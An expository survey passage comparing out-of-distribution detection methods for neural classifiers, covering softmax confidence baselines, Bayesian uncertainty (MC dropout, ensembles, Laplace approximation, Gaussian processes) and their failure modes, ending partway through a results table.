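# Out-of-distribution detection: ODIN, Bayesian uncertainty, generative density models and contrastive learning compared

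## The detection problem and the first softmax baseline, to 2016

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. For example, an image classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs will label an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no output for anything else. It can even do so with high confidence, because the aeroplane picture may happen to contain features that separate cats from dogs, as Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025).

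The arithmetic of a classifier makes this unavoidable. A neural network first converts the image into a vector of numbers, its features, usually in the second-to-last layer. The last layer combines the features into one raw number per class, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

These probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows. If the aeroplane produces a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the softmax gives 95% for cat. Logits of 104 and 101 would give the same 95%, because only the differences between logits matter. The output therefore compares cat with dog but does not measure whether the picture resembles either.

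Forcing a classifier to choose between cat and dog does no harm as long as every input is one or the other. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The assumption routinely fails in deployment. Users upload selfies to a food classifier, and a self-driving car encounters an object that wasn't in its training images. The car should then warn the driver and hand over control.

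### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an OOD input comes from a different one. The difference can be a covariate shift or a semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when a dog classifier receives images of blurred or cartoon dogs. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a test dataset for new classes, P(x) differs between training and test while P(y|x) does not, where x is the input and y its label. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, as when a cat-dog classifier receives an image of an aeroplane.

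Researchers mostly want a classifier to cope with covariate shift, since a blurred photo of a dog still has a correct label, so OOD detection mainly targets semantic shift. But which inputs count as OOD depends partly on the classifier's purpose. Yang and colleagues offer a second definition, under which an OOD input is one to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. For example, a hospital may want its image classifier to refuse any scan unlike the training scans, even if the correct diagnosis is one of the classifier's classes.

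OOD inputs are also classed as near or far according to how closely they resemble the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort the test sets this way in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark for detectors. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as bird and truck, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects such as apples and bottles. The far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to group the test sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how difficult they were for existing detectors, and "near-OOD" there means little more than hard to detect.

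D'Angelo and Henning write in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) that there is "no universal mathematical definition" of an OOD input, and that without one nobody can derive guarantees for a detector. In their paper, they count an input as OOD if it is improbable under the training distribution or lies outside it altogether. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one for whole distributions instead of single inputs. They call a distribution OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of its probability and a vanishingly small part of the ID distribution's probability.

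The two proposals differ on easy cases. A real but very unusual photograph of a dog is OOD by D'Angelo and Henning's criterion, while Zhang and colleagues' definition does not classify single photographs. Read literally, this definition also makes a collection of cartoon dogs OOD if the training distribution contains no cartoons, although Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID because the label "dog" still applies. In practice, experimenters choose a dataset and declare it OOD. Li and colleagues question whether a classifier trained only on ID classes can tell if an input is OOD, however OOD is defined.

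Several older tasks resemble OOD detection. Anomaly detection looks for inputs that deviate from a predefined normal, such as scratched parts on an assembly line. It treats all normal inputs as one group and need not sort them into classes. An anomaly can also be a rare draw from the training distribution itself. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) adds that, unlike in OOD detection, the training data may contain some unlabelled anomalies. Open-set recognition is nearly the same problem as OOD detection, but its researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown, whereas OOD researchers use entire other datasets as the unknowns.

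Detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting a classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. If the cat-dog classifier labels a badly lit cat "dog", a perfect error detector would flag the picture, but a perfect OOD detector would accept it because it is ID.

### Scores, thresholds and rare events

Nearly every detector computes one number for each input, the detection score s(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≥ τ, the detector accepts the input as ID; otherwise it flags the input as OOD. A higher score means the input is more likely to be ID. Raising τ catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID ones, so a single accuracy figure is not very informative, and researchers report two other measures.

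FPR95 and AUROC both treat ID as the positive class. The true positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. If three ID inputs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two OOD inputs score 0.95 and 0.50, the ID input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 67%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

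The convention goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows it. Zhang and colleagues instead count OOD as positive. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the scores change sign too. But FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones, so two papers can report different FPR95 values for the same detector on the same data.

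Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can matter most in use. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. Its FPR95 is 5% and its AUROC must exceed 90%. The detector catches 950 of the OOD inputs, but it also rejects 5% of the 999,000 ID inputs, which makes 49,950 false alarms. Under 2% of its 50,900 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, with the same 950 catches, the detector could reject no more than about one ID input in a thousand.

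Whether this is tolerable depends on the consequences of an alarm. A person who must examine each alarm would find 52 or 53 false ones for every real one. If the system can decline to answer when an alarm is raised, the same detector looks much better, because the OOD share falls from one in 1,000 of all inputs to about one in 19,000 of those it accepts.

### Reject rules before deep learning

Engineers wanted classifiers to hold back doubtful answers long before neural networks became common. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the standard rule. If the most likely class has probability P given the input, choosing it will be wrong with probability 1 − P, so the system should reject the input whenever 1 − P exceeds a threshold t. Dalitz explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (2009) that no other rule rejects fewer inputs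 for a given error rate, and that the best t equals the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If referring a case to a human is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the system should reject the input whenever no class reaches 90% probability.

The proof requires the true probabilities and a complete list of classes. If the list is complete, the only reason to reject an input is that two or more classes fit it about equally well. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson called this an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject for inputs so far from all training examples that they probably belong to no known class. Dalitz notes that adding a class called "unknown" does not solve the problem, because the training data contain no sample of the unknown from which to estimate its distribution.

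Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the same split to what a model learns. An ordinary classifier learns P(y|x), how labels depend on inputs, which supports ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection requires knowing P(x), how common inputs of each kind were in training. Bishop proposed estimating P(x) directly in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop argued that novel inputs are an important source of error in networks already in routine use, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The method fits a second model to the training inputs, without their labels, and refuses a prediction wherever the estimated density is low, because the classifier saw too few examples there to be reliable. This approach remained attractive for more than two decades, until Nalisnick,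 Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found deep density models that gave unfamiliar images higher density than their own training data.

On this account, a threshold on class probabilities should have been the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. Dalitz said such a threshold might catch some outliers, but only as a random side effect.

### The maximum softmax probability

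Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that in deep networks the effect was anything but random. Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class:

s(x) = max over k of p_k

A threshold on MSP has the same form as Chow's rule, with the network's softmax output in place of the true probabilities. It needs no retraining and no OOD examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to detect misclassified ID inputs and, separately, to detect OOD inputs. They also tried measuring how far the whole softmax output differs from a uniform distribution over the classes, and got very similar results.

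They began with three image collections: the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. MSP distinguished correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The AUROC fell as the classifiers' error rates rose from 1.7% to 20.7%. Wrong answers still had high probabilities, averaging 86% on MNIST.

For OOD inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel used scene photographs from the SUN dataset, characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST), and random noise. In the text tests, they held back some subjects from collections of newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories, or gave tweets and weblogs to a network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of their results follow.

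| Training data | OOD inputs | Mean MSP on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
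| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | 72% | 92% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier gave pure noise an average probability of 91%, which is far too high if read as the chance of being right. The softmax inflates probabilities because it uses the exponential function, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. The scores still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because detection depends only on their order. If real digits mostly score above 99%, a threshold at 99% will accept most digits and reject inputs that score 91%, however inflated both scores are.

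Detection therefore depends on where the ID scores lie. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 77%, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. The likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 classifier, which has to choose among a hundred classes and is wrong a fifth of the time, is less confident on ID images, so more of them score as low as the noise.

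The detector scored 61% on the weblogs, little better than guessing. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that this test was unusually close to the training data. But near-OOD inputs are always close to the training data, and they are also the ones a person would be most likely to miss.

Base rates also affect these results, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) too, where precision is the share of alarms that are right. In the Reuters test with two held-out subjects, 4.5% of the stories were OOD. MSP's AUROC was 92%, but its AUPR for finding OOD stories was 56%. A random detector would have had an AUPR of 4.5%, so MSP was useful, though far less dependable than its AUROC suggests.

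Some of the tests involved no new classes. A classifier that judged whether film reviews were favourable received product reviews, and MSP detected them with an AUROC of 95%. But a product review is also either favourable or unfavourable, so this was a covariate shift, and many researchers would now want the classifier to answer. The same holds for most of the speech tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed recordings of English speech with noise from airports, trains and restaurants, quiet enough for a listener to follow the words. The noise more than doubled the errors of a network that transcribed speech sounds. MSP detected all eight kinds of noise with an AUROC of at least 98%, and Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave out the network's "blank" output to get these results, since it otherwise took most of the probability at most moments.

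A second speech network showed that MSP detects unfamiliar inputs to the extent that they confuse the classifier. This network classified single moments of sound, and the added noise raised its error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. The average AUROC of MSP fell to 80%, and to 68% for restaurant noise. An input can be unfamiliar without being confusing, which is the distinction between novelty and ambiguity that the older literature described.

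Hendrycks and Gimpel narrowed the gap with an addition they called an abnormality module. They attached a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features, and trained another small network to tell clean inputs from artificially corrupted ones, partly by how badly the reconstruction matched. In the speech test, the only corruption used in training was synthetic noise, yet the module raised the average AUROC on the real-world noises and the Chinese speech from 80% to 97%. In a similar test on MNIST, the average rose from 93% to 100%. The module required extra training and a choice of corruptions in advance, whereas MSP could be used with any classifier as it was. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked later researchers to compare new detectors with MSP on text as well as images, because a method that works on images may not work on text.

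## Bayesian uncertainty as a detector, from 2015

The maximum softmax probability comes from a single trained network, but many other settings of the weights would fit the same training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps many of these settings instead of one. Researchers hoped that the resulting networks would agree on ID inputs, where the training data constrain their predictions, and disagree on OOD inputs. A detector could then flag the inputs that cause the most disagreement.

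The approach starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution that describes which weights w are plausible before training. Given training inputs x₁, …, x_n with labels y₁, …, y_n, together called D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_n | x_n, w)

A set of weights has a high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and gives the training labels high probability. Ordinary training searches for the single most probable w. The Bayesian prediction for a new input x averages over all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

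p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trace the hope back to MacKay, who found experimentally in 1992 that the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks is high in regions without training data. But nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network of useful size, so researchers average the outputs of a limited number of networks. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain those networks.

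### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. They run the same input through the network T times, with a new random choice of units each time, and average the T outputs. The spread of the outputs measures the network's uncertainty. The method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, needs no retraining if the network was trained with dropout.

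Their justification comes from variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to minimise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so a network with dropout is a random draw from a distribution over weight matrices. Gal and Ghahramani used this distribution as q to approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. They showed that minimising the KL divergence leads to the same objective as ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights. On this reading, networks that had already been trained with dropout contained an approximate posterior.

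In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained a digit classifier on MNIST and tested it on 12 images of a 1 rotated by increasing angles. It classified the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. Over 100 runs with dropout on, the outputs for the upright digit stayed close together. For the images in the middle, the probability of the top class varied almost all the way from 0 to 1, even though a single run could give the digit 5 a probability near 1.

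They also trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and asked for predictions far beyond the last one. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted a senseless value. MC dropout produced an equally poor average, but in networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, the spread around that average grew with distance from the data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded.

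That dependence on a design choice suggested early on that the method had problems, and other researchers doubted the Bayesian interpretation itself. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, objected that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, whereas engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. They found it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights, which suggested that an average over separate networks might work better.

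### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a small set of networks with the same architecture, trained independently on the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights, show it the training examples in a different random order, and average the networks' predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks. The random starting weights are enough to make the networks differ, because training can arrive at many different solutions. Each network trains on all the data. The older practice of training each network on a random resample made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

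Their method also includes adversarial training as an optional step. For each training example, they compute a tiny change to the input that increases the network's error, then train on the altered copy with the original label. This makes predictions smoother around the training data. It helped on MNIST but made little difference on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, once the ensemble had several members.

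Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, since the method uses no prior and computes no posterior. They argued that this could be an advantage because Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and with enough data it settles on that model. An ensemble combines models, which can help when none of them is true.

To test the method on OOD inputs, they trained networks on MNIST digits and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. On notMNIST letters, entropy rose much faster with each added network than with each added run of MC dropout, which still gave many letters an entropy near zero. Results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 objects. Ensembles also improved ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet,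 the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

The ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. All the networks had learned that a vertical stroke is a 1, and training more of them would not have changed that.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the averaged prediction combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and it shrinks with more training data. Only epistemic uncertainty should indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

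The two can be separated by comparing the average prediction with the individual ones. Let p_w(y) be the probability that the network with weights w gives to label y, let E_w denote the average over networks, and let p̄(y) = E_w[p_w(y)]. With logarithms to base 2, the total uncertainty in bits is the entropy of the average prediction:

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y)

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, E_w[H(p_w)]. The epistemic part is what remains:

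I = H(p̄) − E_w[H(p_w)]

Since p̄ is the average of p_w, the first term equals −E_w[Σ_y p_w(y) log p̄(y)]. Putting this into the definition of I gives

I = E_w[Σ_y p_w(y) log(p_w(y) / p̄(y))]

The sum inside the brackets is the KL divergence between one network's prediction and the average prediction. It can't be negative, so I is zero only if all the networks make the same prediction. For an ensemble, I equals the measure of disagreement that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used, divided by the number of networks. I is also the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the label. A detector can use −I as its score to match the convention that higher scores mean ID.

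With two networks and two classes, the split works out as follows.

| Network A | Network B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Two networks that each predict 50/50 have the same average prediction, and therefore the same total entropy, as two confident networks that contradict each other. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, warn that a detector based on total entropy will mistake ambiguous ID inputs for OOD ones. Mutual information avoids this mistake, but it can miss an OOD input that total entropy would flag, because the input may leave every network undecided in the same way.

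If both networks confidently choose the same wrong class, both scores are low and the detector accepts the input as in-distribution. This happened with the letter "I". A Bayesian detector therefore depends on the networks disagreeing where there is no training data, and the formula doesn't ensure that they do.

### How uncertainty behaves under shift

By 2019 there were many approximations, and most had been compared only on inputs like their training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison on images, text, advertising records and bacterial DNA. For images, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers on images of house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the ten classes.

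Ovadia and colleagues tested methods including a single network, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, temperature scaling and stochastic variational inference. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number, chosen on held-out ID data so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy. Stochastic variational inference fits a probability distribution to each weight. They also tested dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone, which takes much less computation.

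Their main measure for the corrupted images was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a classifier is right on 70% of the images it classifies with about 90% confidence, that group has a gap of 20 points. The table gives the median calibration error over all the corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of those test sets exceeded.

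| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| MC dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
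| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee it on corrupted ones. Ensembles performed best under severe corruption. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated, so the gain did not come simply from having more weights. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. An ensemble of ten takes ten times the computation and storage of one network, while MC dropout multiplies the computation but stores only one set of weights.

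A well-calibrated model can still be poor at detection, which depends only on the order of the scores. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how MSP ranks inputs, so it can improve calibration without improving detection. Calibration error also cannot be computed for an OOD input, because none of the classes is its correct label. Ovadia and colleagues instead compared histograms of entropy and confidence for OOD inputs, and did not report AUROC.

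The histograms were less encouraging than the table and showed that most methods trained on MNIST were confidently wrong about the letters of notMNIST. Variational inference did best there, but Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems such as ImageNet, so rankings on MNIST were a poor guide to other data. For text, they trained on ten of the 20 newsgroups and held out the other ten. Only ensembles consistently had higher entropy on the unseen groups.

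The DNA test most resembles practical OOD detection. The classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on sequences from those ten and 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct, counting every prediction on an OOD sequence as an error.

### Confidence far from the data

Averaging several networks cannot remove a defect that they all share. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly all ReLU classifiers have one. A ReLU unit computes a straight line on either side of zero, so a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. After some point, αx stays in one region for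 good, and there the logits are

f(αx) = αVx + a

where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. The difference between two logits then grows in proportion to α. If the top logit leads by 2α in a two-class problem, the confidence is 88% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 5. It approaches 100% as α increases, although the input moves ever further from anything in the training data.

The only condition is that no two rows of V are the same, because identical rows would tie two classes in that region. Dividing the logits by a temperature only moves the effect to a larger α. Hein and colleagues concluded that no method that uses only the classifier's outputs can identify these inputs as OOD.

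An ensemble of ReLU networks may still flag such an input, but only if its members become certain of different classes. If they all become certain of the same class, their disagreement falls to zero. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow forever. Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that received high confidence. They reduced the problem by filling half of each training batch with noise images, altering these to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, and training the network to be uncertain about the altered images. This training also lowered confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets.

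They contrasted ReLU networks with an older, distance-aware design, the radial basis function (RBF) network. Its logit for class k depends on the distance between the input and each training example x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The numbers α_kl are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly zero too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

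r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where the logarithms are natural and A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, any input more than about 2.2 units from every training example receives probabilities between 45% and 55%. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to obtain a similar guarantee for neural networks of other kinds.

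Kristiadi and colleagues offered a partial answer that keeps the ReLU network and makes only its last layer Bayesian. This also needs far less storage, because a last layer may have only a few thousand weights. A Gaussian distribution over ten million weights, with all their correlations, would need a table of 100 trillion entries.

For two classes, let φ be the features that the network computes for an input, and give the last-layer weights a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The averaged prediction for class 1 is then approximately σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and

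z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the ordinary logit, and the denominator grows with the uncertainty about it. If the features become α times larger, the numerator grows in proportion to α, and eventually so does the denominator, so z levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit is at most ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction in which the weights are most certain. Confidence far from the data therefore stays below 100%. They proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights, so the method that needs less computation has the same kind of guarantee.

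They obtained the Gaussian with the Laplace approximation, which uses the trained weights as the mean and sets the covariance from the curvature of the training objective around them. Where the objective is flat, the data constrain the weights only weakly, so the variance is large. The method can be applied to a network that is already trained. With two classes, it also doesn't change any predicted label, because z always has the same sign as the original logit.

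A bound below 100% is weaker than it may sound. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for typical training inputs, and its weight has a mean of 2. The formula gives these confidences:

| Variance of the weight | Feature = 1 | Feature grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 4 | 78% | 83% |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a larger prior variance lowers confidence on familiar inputs as well as distant ones, and they warned against setting it too high. In every row, the distant input gets more confidence than the familiar one, so a threshold on confidence would still accept it. The result can be better with many features, because the variance may be large in directions that the training data did not constrain. In a two-dimensional example by Kristiadi and colleagues, confidence was high near the data and low elsewhere. Detection depends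 on familiar inputs getting more confidence than distant ones, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Ovadia and colleagues tested other last-layer approximations and found them no better than a single network on SVHN.

### Testing the hope with exact inference

When a Bayesian detector failed, its defenders could blame the approximate posterior, because networks drawn from the true posterior might disagree on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning set out to test this explanation by removing the approximation.

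They began with a thought experiment in which there are only two possible hypotheses, g and h, which give different answers for every input. The data come from g, so after enough observations the posterior rules out h. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero everywhere, including for inputs unlike any in the data. Bayesian inference has worked perfectly, yet it provides no means of detecting OOD inputs. For detection to work, the prior must include many functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

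D'Angelo and Henning tested whether neural networks avoid this objection because they can represent a great many functions. They used a case in which exact inference is possible. With a suitable prior over its weights, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The network's architecture determines the kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, the posterior has an exact formula.

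They first considered the RBF kernel, which depends only on distance:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2l²)

The length scale l sets how quickly the covariance fades. The posterior variance at a new input x* has the form

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ_i β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

where the β_i depend on x* and the training inputs. The first term is the uncertainty before training, which is the same everywhere for this kernel. The sum is large only if x* is close to training inputs, much like a standard estimate of the density p(x). The variance is thus roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. With a single noise-free training point, it is 0 at that point, 0.63 at a distance of l and 0.98 at 2l. Here the hope is justified, and for a reason that one can write down.

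This reasoning fails for the kernel of a ReLU network, because the uncertainty before training varies from place to place and the covariance does not simply fall with distance. A ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added in each layer) is an extreme case. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so all such networks that fit a noise-free observation at x also agree at 100x, however far that is from the data.

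D'Angelo and Henning tested networks with bias terms on two clusters of points in the plane. The networks solved the task, but the ReLU kernel's uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. On a harder dataset of two concentric rings, the ReLU networks failed to show high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings.

They also examined finite networks, since infinitely wide ones might have been a special case. For this they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle through the space of weights. It is slow but represents the posterior more faithfully than dropout or a Laplace approximation. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the matching Gaussian process. Networks with cosine or RBF units behaved much like the RBF kernel, so whether the detector worked depended on the choice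 of unit. The prior over the weights also mattered, since two priors that fitted the same data well produced very different uncertainty away from it.

The RBF kernel was not a general solution either. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, using 1,000 images per pair. The RBF kernel classified well but was not notably good at detecting OOD images. A short length scale left some test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, while a long one put some OOD images inside it. No setting avoided both errors, because some OOD images were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were. Hein and colleagues' RBF network measures the same kind of distance, so its guarantee would not help with such images.

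An infinitely wide ReLU network was more uncertain about one ordinary test digit than about one picture of clothing. In the slices of image space that D'Angelo and Henning plotted, the images with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

They also argued that good detection can conflict with good generalisation. They compared two models on data that follow a repeating wave, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel, which encodes the knowledge that the pattern repeats. On held-out data, the periodic model had about half the mean squared error (0.014 against 0.029), although both figures varied a good deal. But it was also confident far outside the range of the training data, where the RBF model became uncertain. Knowledge that narrows down the possible functions improves predictions, but it also removes the disagreement between those functions that a detector relies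 on.

Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as OOD. If the wave does continue, the periodic model is right to be confident, and the distant inputs are not OOD in the sense of inputs to which the model cannot or should not generalise. They are still OOD by D'Angelo and Henning's criterion, which is only that an input was improbable under the training distribution. Bayesian uncertainty measures doubt about the answer, and a model can have good reason to be sure of its answer to an unfamiliar input.

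Most of this evidence comes from small regression problems, and the explanation of the RBF kernel's success does not directly apply to classification. However, D'Angelo and Henning found the same contrast between ReLU networks and the other two kinds in a two-dimensional classification task. The thought experiment alone refutes the claim that exact Bayesian inference must detect OOD inputs, but it does not show how often Bayesian detectors work in practice.

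### When training data are scarce

More recent experiments suggest that Bayesian neural networks can work well when there is little training data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained classifiers on between 500 and 5,000 images. They reasoned that a single network easily overfits so few examples and becomes confident about every input, and that a prior limits this. They trained their Bayesian networks with variational inference and averaged each prediction over 500 sampled sets of weights.

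For MNIST, the OOD images showed clothing, letters, Japanese script and other characters. For CIFAR-10, they came from SVHN, CIFAR-100, a scene dataset and a texture dataset. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on ID images and its AUROC averaged over the four OOD datasets.

| Training images | Accuracy, single / Bayesian | Entropy, single network | Total entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian |
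|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 84% / 93% | 47% | 86% | 87% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 88% / 95% | 73% | 92% | 90% |
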